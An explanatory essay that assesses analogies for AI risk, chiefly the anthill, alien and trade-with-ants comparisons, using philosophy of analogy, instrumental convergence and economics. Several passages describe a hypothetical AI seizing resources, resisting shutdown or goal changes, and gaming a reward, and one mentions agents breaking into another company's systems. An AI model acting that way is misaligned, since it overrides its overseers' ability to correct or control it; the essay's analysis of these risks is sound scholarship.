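# Ants, aliens and other analogies for AI risk

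## What an argument from analogy claims

People often argue about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something else. They have in mind a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. No agreed example exists yet, so they start from cases that people know or can imagine. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the comparison with ants famous. Humans flood anthills without hating ants, and a superintelligence might treat humans the same way. Others argue that we would prepare if aliens announced that they were coming, so we should prepare for superintelligence too. Aliens are also used to argue the opposite, that they may hear our radio signals and nobody takes precautions, so perhaps AI calls for none either.

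Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to work out when an argument of this kind is a good one.

### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar case, the target. In outline:

- The source has features A and B, and it also has outcome Q.
- The target has features A and B.
- So the target probably has Q, or something like it.

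The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, and how strongly the premises support it varies enormously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a strong example and a weak one. In the strong example, engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same mathematics governs both. In the weak one, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabit them.

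The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced the usual terms in 1921. The known similarities between source and target are the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and the features of the source not yet checked in the target are the neutral analogy. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, arranged these in a table in 1966. Her simplest example, which Paul Bartha reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015), is a table for considering whether there are humans on the Moon.

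| Earth (source) | Moon (target) | Keynes's term |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive analogy |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative analogy |
| humans | ? | neutral analogy |

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and the relations down a column vertical. The argument for humans on the Moon fails because of the vertical relations. Humans can live on Earth partly because it has an atmosphere, which the Moon lacks. The round shape that the Moon shares with Earth has little to do with it.

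Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an analogy, because resemblances are easy to find. John Stuart Mill came close to this method in the nineteenth century when he held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. A lack of surface resemblance doesn't defeat an argument from analogy either. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The anthill analogy therefore doesn't fail just because a superintelligence would look nothing like a dam builder.

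Hesse proposed three requirements in place of counting similarities: the two cases must have observable similarities, the vertical relations must be causal, and no essential property or causal relation of the source may be known to be missing from the target. The third requirement explains why physicists gave up a very useful comparison of heat with a fluid. They found that heat is not conserved, and conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. The second requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell, and conjectured that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points, only a strong correlation, but his conjecture was still reasonable.

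In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) loosened the causal requirement to allow other kinds of connection. According to Bartha, a good analogical argument must articulate a clear relationship that is capable of generalization, which involves two conditions. First, the source must have a definite connection between the shared features and the outcome, which Bartha calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it. In mathematics, the connection may be a proof. In arguments about what ants, aliens or machines will do, it is nearly always a cause, so the first condition requires the shared features to be the ones that cause the outcome.

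John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the bare form of an analogy permits far too many inferences, and that more elaborate templates, including Hesse's and Bartha's, never quite escape this problem. In his view, facts about the particular subject justify each analogy. When Galileo saw points of light on the Moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, he could infer mountains because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Bartha (2020) replied to Norton but granted that there is no universal formal schema for analogical reasoning. On either view, the form of the ant argument can't settle whether it is sound, so anyone judging it has to look at why humans flood anthills and how engineers make AI systems.

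### A worked example from pharmacology

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects too.

The source is morphine and the target is meperidine. The positive analogy consists of their similar chemical structure and the curved tail both produce, and the outcome Q is pain relief. The tail is especially important because no other known drug produced it, which suggested that the two compounds might act on the body in the same way. That shared action, if it existed, would also relieve pain. This connection was a guess, because Schaumann did not know all the factors involved.

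This inference is easily confused with a different one, from mice to humans. The curved tail was evidence about what meperidine does in a mouse. Researchers learned that it relieves pain in people by testing it on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans. The analogy gave them a reason to run those tests, whose results gave them reason to believe the drug worked. For superintelligence, there is no equivalent of the human test. Researchers can experiment on the systems they have, which is roughly like testing on rats and rabbits, but applying the results to a far more capable system is itself an inference by analogy.

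### Three uses of an analogy

Speakers use analogies for different purposes, and an objection that destroys one use may leave another untouched.

The least demanding use of an analogy is illustration. A physics teacher may compare current in a wire to water in a pipe, because voltage is proportional to current just as pressure difference is proportional to flow. The teacher's claim about wires is based on measurements of wires, so a student who finds the pipes confusing can ignore them. The anthill analogy is also an illustration when the speaker has already argued, on other grounds, that a superintelligence would want what humans have and would not care much what happened to them.

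An analogy can also support a possibility claim, the claim that something can happen. One sound example may be enough. A single flooded anthill shows that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one without malice. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a slightly stronger conclusion of this type, which it calls modal, that an idea has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation. Most analogies in mathematics, and many in science, are meant to support only this kind of conclusion.

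A likelihood claim, that something will probably happen, needs evidence about how often the outcome occurs or what causes it. Estimating how often it occurs requires a reference class, a set of past cases from which to take a frequency, and an anthill is only one case. Charles Darwin wrote in an 1860 letter that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, along with what was known of the struggle for existence and of variation, made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". He then tested whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, and the case for it rested on those facts.

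People debating AI tend to confuse the different uses of analogy. A speaker says that something could happen, and the audience takes this as a prediction that it will. Critics then attack a forecast the speaker may never have made, or the speaker responds to challenges to the forecast by claiming only that the outcome is possible. Some writers would rather not use analogies for AI at all.

### Four questions to ask of any analogy

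Hesse's and Bartha's conditions come down to a few questions that one can put to ants and aliens alike.

1. **What in the source causes the outcome?** An argument that names no cause has only a list of resemblances behind it.
2. **Does the target share that cause?** Sharing other features is beside the point, as with the roundness of the Moon.
3. **Does some difference block the outcome or reverse it?**
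4. **Would an equally close source give the opposite answer?**

English law has a clear example of a difference that blocks an analogy. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because a consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the principle by analogy to an engineering firm whose careless repair brought down a lift. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew of the defects. His case was similar to the ginger beer case in many ways, but it lacked a feature on which liability depended.

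Some differences between two cases strengthen an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 the scientist Christopher McKay used this to suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars 3.5 billion years ago was less like Antarctica than present-day Mars, which is also freezing, but it is the better candidate because it was probably warmer and cold works against life. A difference is a disanalogy, meaning that it weakens or reverses the inference, only when it bears on the cause of the inferred feature.

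The fourth question identifies arguments that pass only when one considers a single source. Reid reasoned from Earth to the other planets. He could have started from the Moon, which also travels round the sun, receives its light and turns on an axis, but is lifeless. By the similarities on his list, the Moon is about as good a source as Earth, and it leads to the opposite conclusion. When two equally close sources lead to opposite conclusions, we need knowledge of what life requires to decide between them.

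### Misalignment and the argument about resources

For most AI comparisons, the second question is the hard one. Humans flood anthills because they want the land or the water, and it is not obvious why a machine would want anything similar. The usual answer is that the system is misaligned and that resources are useful for almost any goal.

A misaligned system has goals that differ from what its makers or users want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several definitions of misalignment. Some concern a system's goals and others its behaviour, but he finds in all of them the idea of something unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. He adds that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but no cause for concern. A dangerous system would have to put so little weight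 on human interests that some other goal could outweigh them entirely.

The argument about resources is that energy, money and computing power help with nearly every task, so a system has a reason to gather them even if it does not value them for their own sake. A machine meant to clean a factory, an example from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is far more likely to succeed if it can gather the inputs it needs, and the same is true of a system meant to cure a disease or count grains of sand. Such a system also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then do nothing more for its goal, and a reason to stop people from changing the goal, because a successor with a different goal would abandon the present one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate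 aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which does not guarantee concern for humans.

Thorstad's main objection is that something can be useful for a system's goal without the system pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system might likewise have several goals that restrain one another. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. For example, one agent, rewarded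 for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such failures belong largely to simple systems. He reports that the language model GPT-4o, asked whether it would give every living human a tumour in order to cure cancer faster, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The logical gap he identifies does not depend on that exchange, which is weak evidence because a model's answer in conversation may not match its conduct when it acts on its own. Thorstad himself observes that a system with hostile plans would hardly announce them.

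In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states the power-seeking thesis precisely to find out how much of it is true. He imagines an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To represent ignorance of what the agent wants, he draws its preferences at random. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a larger range of outcomes and of probabilities over outcomes. Under several precise definitions of "larger", an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose the position that gives it more power. Tarsney therefore finds "an element of truth" in the thesis.

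He also proves that the result doesn't cover every case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, with each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome takes the first option, because it is then certain to be satisfied, while the second gives it an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants exactly one outcome takes the second, which gives it a 3/12 chance instead of 1/9. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, no one can say which option a random agent will probably prefer.

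The gaps close when an agent can gain near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost anything can satisfy almost any preference. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for AI systems with a good chance of gaining that kind of control. It is much less predictive for systems in a world of many powerful parties, where a grab for power is risky and means giving up other things the agent might value. He also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems would resemble random draws. Developers train their systems towards particular ends, so the case for danger needs a further argument that this training is hard to get right.

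## The anthill argument for harm without malice

The comparison of humans with ants predates the computer. In H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), an artilleryman who has seen Martians rout the British army tells the narrator that this was never a war, any more than there is war between men and ants. He says ants build their cities and have their wars and revolutions until men want them out of the way, "and then they go out of the way". When he starts to qualify the comparison, the narrator finishes for him, "We're eatable ants." The Martians feed on human blood, and the soldier expects them to keep people in cages. Wells used ants to convey a hopeless imbalance of power rather than indifference, because his Martians have a use for humans.

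Hawking used the comparison to argue that AI could harm people through indifference when he answered questions from the public on Reddit on 8 October 2015. According to CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015), he complained that people had misrepresented his view as a fear of evil machines. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He argued that a superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that humans would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project is probably not "an evil ant-hater", but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The project kills the ants even though most people would approve of its purpose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, has reprinted the full answer,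 which ends with a request to teach students how to make AI beneficial.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, used a road instead of a dam in his version of the analogy. He appeared in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which Ducharme (2018) described that April in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*. Fox Business' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying in the film that an AI with a goal will destroy humanity "as a matter of course" if humanity is in its way. He explains that road builders have nothing against ants, but when an anthill is on their route it is "goodbye anthill". Musk said in another interview that the analogy described a risk and not a prediction, so it is a claim about what could happen, although his wording in the film sounds like a forecast.

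Writers still used the comparison in 2026. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* refers to "the so-called ant hill analogy" and gives the example of a construction crew kicking over a nest to build a skyscraper. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, finds it plausible that within 200 years humans might seem like ants to superintelligences, which could dispose of them "even inadvertently", though he doesn't believe in the doomsday scenarios. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) extends the fear to everything people do to animals they consider less intelligent. Much of that is deliberate use, on farms and in laboratories, so this version is closer to Wells's than to Hawking's.

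### The premises

Hawking and Musk make the same argument, which runs as follows:

1. **Power.** One party is so much more powerful that the other cannot stop it.
2. **Project.** The stronger party has a project that needs something the weaker party occupies or depends on.
3. **Indifference.** The stronger party gives little or no weight to the weaker party's survival.
4. **Conclusion.** The project destroys the weaker party as a side effect.

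For engineers and an anthill, all three premises are plain facts. For AI and humans, each of them needs separate support.

The premise about power rests on a forecast. In the same Reddit session, part of which appears in Quartz's *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking said that machines might one day exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) thinks that AI may already have overtaken people, because it can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solve open mathematical problems by itself, which most people can't do. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that being better at tasks is not the same as having power. Anyone who compares humans with animals still has to explain what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people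 who may oppose it.

This is a fair objection, and Wells's novel illustrates it. The Martians defeat the army and then die of bacterial infections. Defenders of the anthill argument can reply that it describes a system that has already gained the necessary power, but then they need another argument for how the system would gain it. The ant analogy doesn't provide one, because humans never had to overpower ants.

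The premise about a project depends on the argument that energy, money and computing power help with nearly any goal. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported a similar warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said that AI systems currently focus mainly on achieving whatever goal people give them, not on human well-being. He warned that even without a bad actor, an AI "may derive subgoals" that make it want to get rid of people.

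The engineer who floods an anthill kills the ants because they live where the water is going. Ants can't switch off the dam, so he has no reason to kill them beforehand. Humans might be able to switch off a machine, which could give it a reason to kill them on purpose, still without hating them. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, mentions another possibility, raised by believers in the danger, that a machine might use human bodies as raw material. In neither case would the deaths be a side effect, so the anthill analogy supports these scenarios less directly than it supports one in which humans are simply in the way.

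Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, doubts that a superintelligence would exterminate humans even if it saw them as a threat, because it could instead deter them, manipulate them or isolate itself from them. If it needed matter and energy, it could leave Earth for the solar system's many asteroids, planets and moons. Kornetzke is right that there are many steps between conflict and extermination. The point about space is less reassuring, because a machine made on Earth would have its power stations and factories here, and would need to build with local materials before it could reach an asteroid. With resources available elsewhere, the machine would give up less by sparing the Earth, but it would still need some reason to do so.

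The more the engineer would lose by sparing the ants, the stronger his reason to spare them must be. Suppose that *L* is what the ants lose if the valley floods, *w* is the weight the engineer gives to their loss, and *c* is what he loses by changing the plan to save them. He changes the plan only if *w* × *L* is greater than *c*. Hatred would make *w* negative. Hawking's point is that the ants drown even when *w* is zero, provided that *c* is above zero. They also drown when *w* is slightly above zero and *c* is large. So the premise of indifference requires only that the engineer cares too little about the ants to change the plan.

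For AI, the usual support for a low *w* is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If it is true, an indifferent superintelligence is possible. But Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. Ants are a reasonable counterexample to the general principle behind this belief. Humans are far more intelligent than ants, and this has led some entomologists to value ants highly, but not road builders.

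### The objection about hatred

The anthill argument works best against people who ask why a machine would want to hurt anyone. Ellis Cashmore (2026) writes in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* that we imagine AI rising against humanity because we attribute to it human emotions and drives that machines don't have. Hawking's engineer has emotions, but the ants die because the project floods their anthill, and they would still die if a machine that felt nothing took over the project. Cashmore also accepts that a lack of feeling doesn't guarantee safety. In Darwin's theory, a lifeform can survive without any conscious desire to, so an unfeeling system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop tendencies towards self-preservation.

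PJ Media's *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026) prints two chatbot answers that differ on the role of malice. A user told xAI's Grok to be "super harsh", and it called humans "emotional parasites". OpenAI's ChatGPT answered that an AI might harm people "not because it hates us" but because they were obstacles to its objective. Neither answer is evidence of what an AI system would do, since chatbots learn from human writing, where both ideas are common. But the objection that machines have no feelings applies only to Grok's answer.

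The engineer in the anthill analogy has a plan, though no malice, but Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford University, denies that AI systems have plans of their own. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he spoke to Yascha Mounk about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and said he would challenge any language that credited such systems with intent or independent goals. The analogy does not answer this objection. To answer it, one would have to show that a system can reliably steer towards a result and do damage on the way, whether or not "intent" is the right word.

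The argument also gives weaker support for indifference than it appears to. It shows that a powerful agent can disregard a weaker one, but not that a superintelligence would disregard humans. The speaker assumes this by choosing ants, which most people do disregard. Jonathan Cook makes the assumption openly in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, writing that "it seems wise to assume" that a superintelligence will have no more regard for us than we have for ants or spiders. This may be a sensible precaution, but an audience that has just pictured the flooded anthill can easily mistake it for a finding.

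The Three Gorges Dam in China shows how much depends on this premise. Its reservoir flooded the homes of more than a million people and a great many anthills. The government moved the people before the water rose, although critics dispute how well it treated them, but it did not move the ants. The state had the power to flood both, but the planners gave some weight to people's lives. Whether a superintelligence would treat humans more like the people or the ants depends on what goals developers manage to give it. The anthill analogy can't help us predict those goals, because ants had no part in making humans.

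### How humans treat ants

Ants remain extremely numerous despite dams and roads. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022) combined 489 studies and estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants (20 × 10<sup>15</sup>), or 2.5 million for every person. Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues considered this estimate conservative. Those ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as all humans. A single estimate can't show whether the number of ants is rising or falling.

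Three kinds of harm to ants are easy to confuse here: destroying a colony, removing a species from a region, and exterminating ants everywhere.

People destroy ant colonies all the time, usually without noticing, and this is all that Hawking and Musk describe. Even a huge project kills only a tiny share of the world's ants. The Three Gorges reservoir flooded about 630 square kilometres of land. If ants were spread evenly over the world's ice-free land, about 100 billion of them, or one in 200,000, would have lived there. They are not spread evenly, so the true share could be several times higher, but it would still be very small.

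Builders sometimes do take anthills into account. German law protects the wood ants that build large mounds in forests. A builder who finds one of their nests on a site needs permission to disturb it, and specialists can dig it up and move it to another wood. In the terms used above, the law has raised *w*, or at least made the builder act as if *w* were higher, and moving the nest keeps *c* low.

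Removing a species from a region is much harder. Invasive ants damage crops, kill native animals and sometimes sting people, so governments have tried to eradicate them. In *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool*, Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues (2016) reviewed these campaigns worldwide and found that most successes were on small areas, typically under ten hectares. One of the largest successes removed red imported fire ants from about 8,300 hectares at the Port of Brisbane in Australia. The same species has survived elsewhere in south-east Queensland, where authorities first found it in 2001. Australian governments committed about A$593 million to fighting it for 2023 to 2027 alone.

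The United States failed on a larger scale. *The Fire Ant Wars* (Buhs, 2004) describes the Department of Agriculture's campaign, begun in 1957, to eradicate imported fire ants from the American South. The biologist E. O. Wilson called the campaign the Vietnam of entomology. Aircraft spread insecticides over millions of acres, killing a lot of wildlife, but the ants spread to more territory.

Both countries attacked fire ants deliberately, so their campaigns can't show how much harm humans do by accident. They do show that a gap in intelligence, however wide, doesn't automatically give the stronger party every kind of power over the weaker. Humans can flood a valley and still be unable to clear one species of ant from part of Queensland, because ants are small, hidden and quick to spread.

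Nobody has ever tried to exterminate all ants. The closest evidence on large-scale unintended harm comes from research on insect decline. *More than 75 percent decline over 27 years in total flying insect biomass in protected areas* (Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues, 2017) bases its estimate on trap catches from 63 German nature reserves. The traps were designed for flying insects, so they were unlikely to catch worker ants, which have no wings. *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances* (Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues, 2020) combines long-term surveys from 1,676 sites. Land insects had declined by about 9 per cent per decade, while freshwater insects had increased by about 11 per cent. The results varied widely from place to place, and the data came largely from Europe and North America. Neither study shows that ants as a group are in danger,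 but both suggest that people can greatly reduce the insects in a region without intending to, since farming and other land use are among the likely causes.

The Rocky Mountain locust is a better example for the anthill argument than any ant. In the 1870s its swarms contained trillions of insects and stripped farms across the American plains. Farmers dragged tar-covered pans over their fields to catch locusts, and some states paid bounties for them, with little effect. Within about thirty years the species was extinct. Lockwood's *Locust* (2004) argues that settlers destroyed it by accident. Between outbreaks the locusts retreated to a few mountain river valleys, where settlers ploughed, irrigated and grazed cattle. If Lockwood is right, ordinary farming wiped out a species that people had failed to wipe out deliberately, because even trillions of locusts depended on a small amount of land.

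### More land than humans have taken

One objection is that humans have never tried to kill all ants, and ants are nowhere near extinction. If a superintelligence treated us as we treat ants, some people would lose their homes or lives to its projects, but most would carry on. A project that killed one human in 200,000, the fraction of ants under the Three Gorges reservoir, would kill about 40,000 people. That would be a terrible disaster, but humanity would survive. Our ordinary treatment of ants is therefore evidence against the claim that a superintelligence would drive us extinct.

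The reply is that ants have survived because of limits on what humans do, and that a more powerful agent might use far more of the land. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, and towns and cities about 1 per cent. Ants live in both. Humans also need soil, plants and air, so they preserve much of what ants live on while looking after themselves. A machine would need electricity, materials and cooling, but not crops or breathable air. It might cover the fields with solar panels and have no reason to leave room for anything else.

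It might not even need to take the land to harm people. Humans use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. An economy that used sixty times as much energy as today's, from nuclear reactors for example, would add about 1 per cent to the heat the planet has to shed. That is close to the warming influence humans have had on the climate so far. At six hundred times today's energy use, the effect would be ten times larger, and people everywhere would suffer from it.

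The reply is right that some differences between the two cases make the danger greater. Ants are partly protected by human weakness and by needs they share with humans, and a superintelligence might have neither the weakness nor the needs. But the analogy doesn't show how much land or energy a machine would use. For the reply to work, the system must want to expand almost without limit, nobody must be able to restrain it, and it must remain indifferent when the damage from its projects spreads from one valley to the whole surface of the planet. Tarsney's results give some support to the first condition for a system within reach of near-absolute power, and much less for a system that has to live among powerful rivals. Unlike ants, humans in its path could also talk to the system and offer it something in return for sparing them.

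## Whether a superintelligence would trade with humans

Hawking's engineer gains nothing by keeping the ants alive. People who doubt that humans would be in the ants' position sometimes suggest that a superintelligence would trade with us instead of killing us, and they are often told that "we don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote an essay about why we don't. She suspects that people who give this answer think humans are too strong to need trade with ants, since we can take whatever they have. In her view, this treats trade as a swap of existing objects, but much of what people buy is work, and humans can't force ants to do work such as cleaning pipes.

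Grace lists many jobs that ants could do for us, such as scrubbing the outsides of skyscrapers, digging a tunnel for a pipe without tearing up the garden, carrying glue to a crack or checking for smoke inside a wall. They could also agree to leave our kitchens. By force, we can get only their soil and a few crumbs. Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. Nobody can describe a job to an ant or promise it something in return. AI systems can talk to people, so if she is right, the obstacle that prevents trade between humans and ants would not exist between AI systems and humans.

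Grace argues that a useful deal needs very few shared concepts, even if a superintelligence's thoughts would be as far above ours as ours are above an ant's. Even ants that understood only that they would live if they moved would be worth bargaining with. She concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, whereas AI may at some point do everything humans can. Humans could then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. But she sees no reason why that point must arrive at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, and even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way.

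Moving out of the way might help humans less than it would help ants. A colony that leaves the kitchen can live in the garden. If a superintelligence wanted one valley, people could move to another, but if it wanted the whole surface of the planet, they would have nowhere to go. The weaker party may also get little in return for leaving, since ants that believed a householder's threat to poison them would leave without being offered honey.

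### What a million ants would cost

Grace tries to show that ants would be worth hiring. A million ants, each eating 2 milligrams of food a day, need 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. Foraging ants usually gather more than they eat themselves, so she guesses that they would want $5. To estimate their work, she uses meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If they take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, they move about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. So the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

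Most of this is guesswork, as she makes clear. The food figure comes from what she calls "a random website", and she assumed the three weeks, the bandicoot, the crumbs and the $5. The figures aren't quite consistent, because a million ants that need 2 kilograms of food a day can't live on 70 grams of meat. If the carcass were a colony's whole diet, the colony would have about 35,000 ants, which would cost 18 cents a day at her rate.

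That correction makes ants cheaper, but the figures still don't establish that they would cost less than a human cleaner. At $35 an hour, $5 buys nearly nine minutes of a cleaner's time, which may be enough to sweep a small room with a wide broom. The estimate also leaves out the cost of checking the ants' work or satisfying a health inspector. Grace thinks cafeteria floors are one of the weakest markets for ants anyway. Her argument needs only one job that ants would do for less than it is worth to us, and leaving a house in exchange for a plate of honey is probably such a job.

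### Replies to the essay

Readers of the essay doubted that communication was the whole obstacle. An ant colony that learned our language might still be unable to plan the cleaning of a floor, judge when it was clean or find the bin after someone moved it. Ants that agreed to leave a house would probably return within a week. Grace partly allowed for this when she wrote that an ant may lack the memory and stable identity to honour a commitment made five minutes earlier. The readers' objection better explains why we don't trade with ants, but it doesn't undermine her point that the analogy between ants and humans fails, because humans can keep agreements for decades.

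Humans are less reliable as a group. If one person in a hundred responded to a machine's ultimatum with sabotage, the machine might find it easier to do without people altogether. The stronger party has to keep the bargain too. A superintelligence would easily understand a promise, but it would need a reason to keep one to people who could not punish it for breaking it.

A stronger objection to the essay is that people can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to train them, yet they own and breed these animals and almost never bargain with them. An owner whose animal won't cooperate can replace it with one that will. Some readers answered that better communication would lead to more bargaining. One would gladly give his dog treats in exchange for not eating deer droppings, but he has no way to explain the offer. Even if he could explain it, he would still own the dog. Farmers have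 used ants against crop pests since about AD 400, an example from Grace's own list, so people can also use an animal's work without communicating with it.

Slavery is stronger evidence than any animal comparison that communication makes trade possible but doesn't guarantee it. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, who were able to understand and keep a bargain, but the owners used force anyway. A stronger party that can get what it wants more easily by force can use a shared language to give orders instead of to trade.

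The remaining reply is that human labour would be too inefficient to be worth trading for. If ants could talk, keep bargains and do some job reliably, people would hire them only until someone built a machine that did the job with fewer resources. A superintelligence could presumably build such a machine for every human task. For example, an AI could ask people to pedal generators to supply it with electricity, and they could understand and do the job, but it would be a very inefficient way to generate power. Someone who pedals at 100 watts for eight hours produces 0.8 kilowatt-hours, worth perhaps 15 cents, and burns several times as much energy in food.

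We don't yet know whether machines will do everything with fewer resources than humans. The human brain runs on only about 20 watts, and for some tasks it may stay competitive for a long time. But people also need housing and farmland. Crops turn roughly 1 per cent of the sunlight falling on them into food, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20 per cent into electricity. A machine would therefore get far more usable energy from a field by covering it with panels to power computers than by growing food for human workers.

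### Comparative advantage

Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Economists call this comparative advantage, and David Ricardo set it out in 1817. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains it with a master who is better than his apprentice at every task. The apprentice should still wind the bobbins, because the master has more valuable things to do. The article argues that much of the panic about AI comes from looking only at which tasks machines do better.

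Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, gives a numerical example in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia makes both faster.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total time without trade | Total time with trade |
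|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

In the time Freedonia needs to make one hotdog, it could make 2.25 buns. Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hotdog. Both countries can gain by trading at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog. Suppose they agree on two. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, then swaps 30 of the buns for 15 hotdogs. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns. Each ends up with 30 of both, and trading saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

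Both sides would gain from this trade however far ahead Freedonia was. If it became a thousand times faster at making both goods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for every hotdog it made. Sylvania would still save five hours, but Freedonia would save only 3.6 seconds. Similarly, a superintelligence could gain something by trading with humans, but the gain may be tiny, and the example leaves out anything else that Freedonia might do with Sylvania's land.

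### When trade protects the weaker party

Ricardo's argument compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) points out that this comparison makes sense only if both parties own themselves and can refuse to trade. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal could together produce more cloth and wine by specialising. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal and ordered its people to make wine, he would still have a reason to assign each country the work it was relatively good at, but how the Portuguese lived would depend on what he wanted.

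To find out when a stronger party would do better to trade, we need to include the cost of keeping the weaker party alive. For a given year, let *V* be what the weaker party's output is worth to the stronger one. Let *R* be what the stronger party could gain by using everything the weaker party lives on for itself, including the land it occupies, the energy it uses and any pay it receives. Let *T* be the cost of taking those things, spread over the years in which the stronger party would have the use of them. Trade then protects the weaker party only if

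*V* ≥ *R* − *T*

A purely selfish stronger party would keep trading only if it gained at least as much from trade as it would from taking the weaker party's resources, after subtracting the effort of taking them. When Freedonia is a thousand times faster than Sylvania, trade saves it a net 3.6 seconds of work. If taking Sylvania's fields would save it four seconds after subtracting the effort of conquest, a purely selfish Freedonia would take them, even though comparative advantage would still make trade beneficial to both countries.

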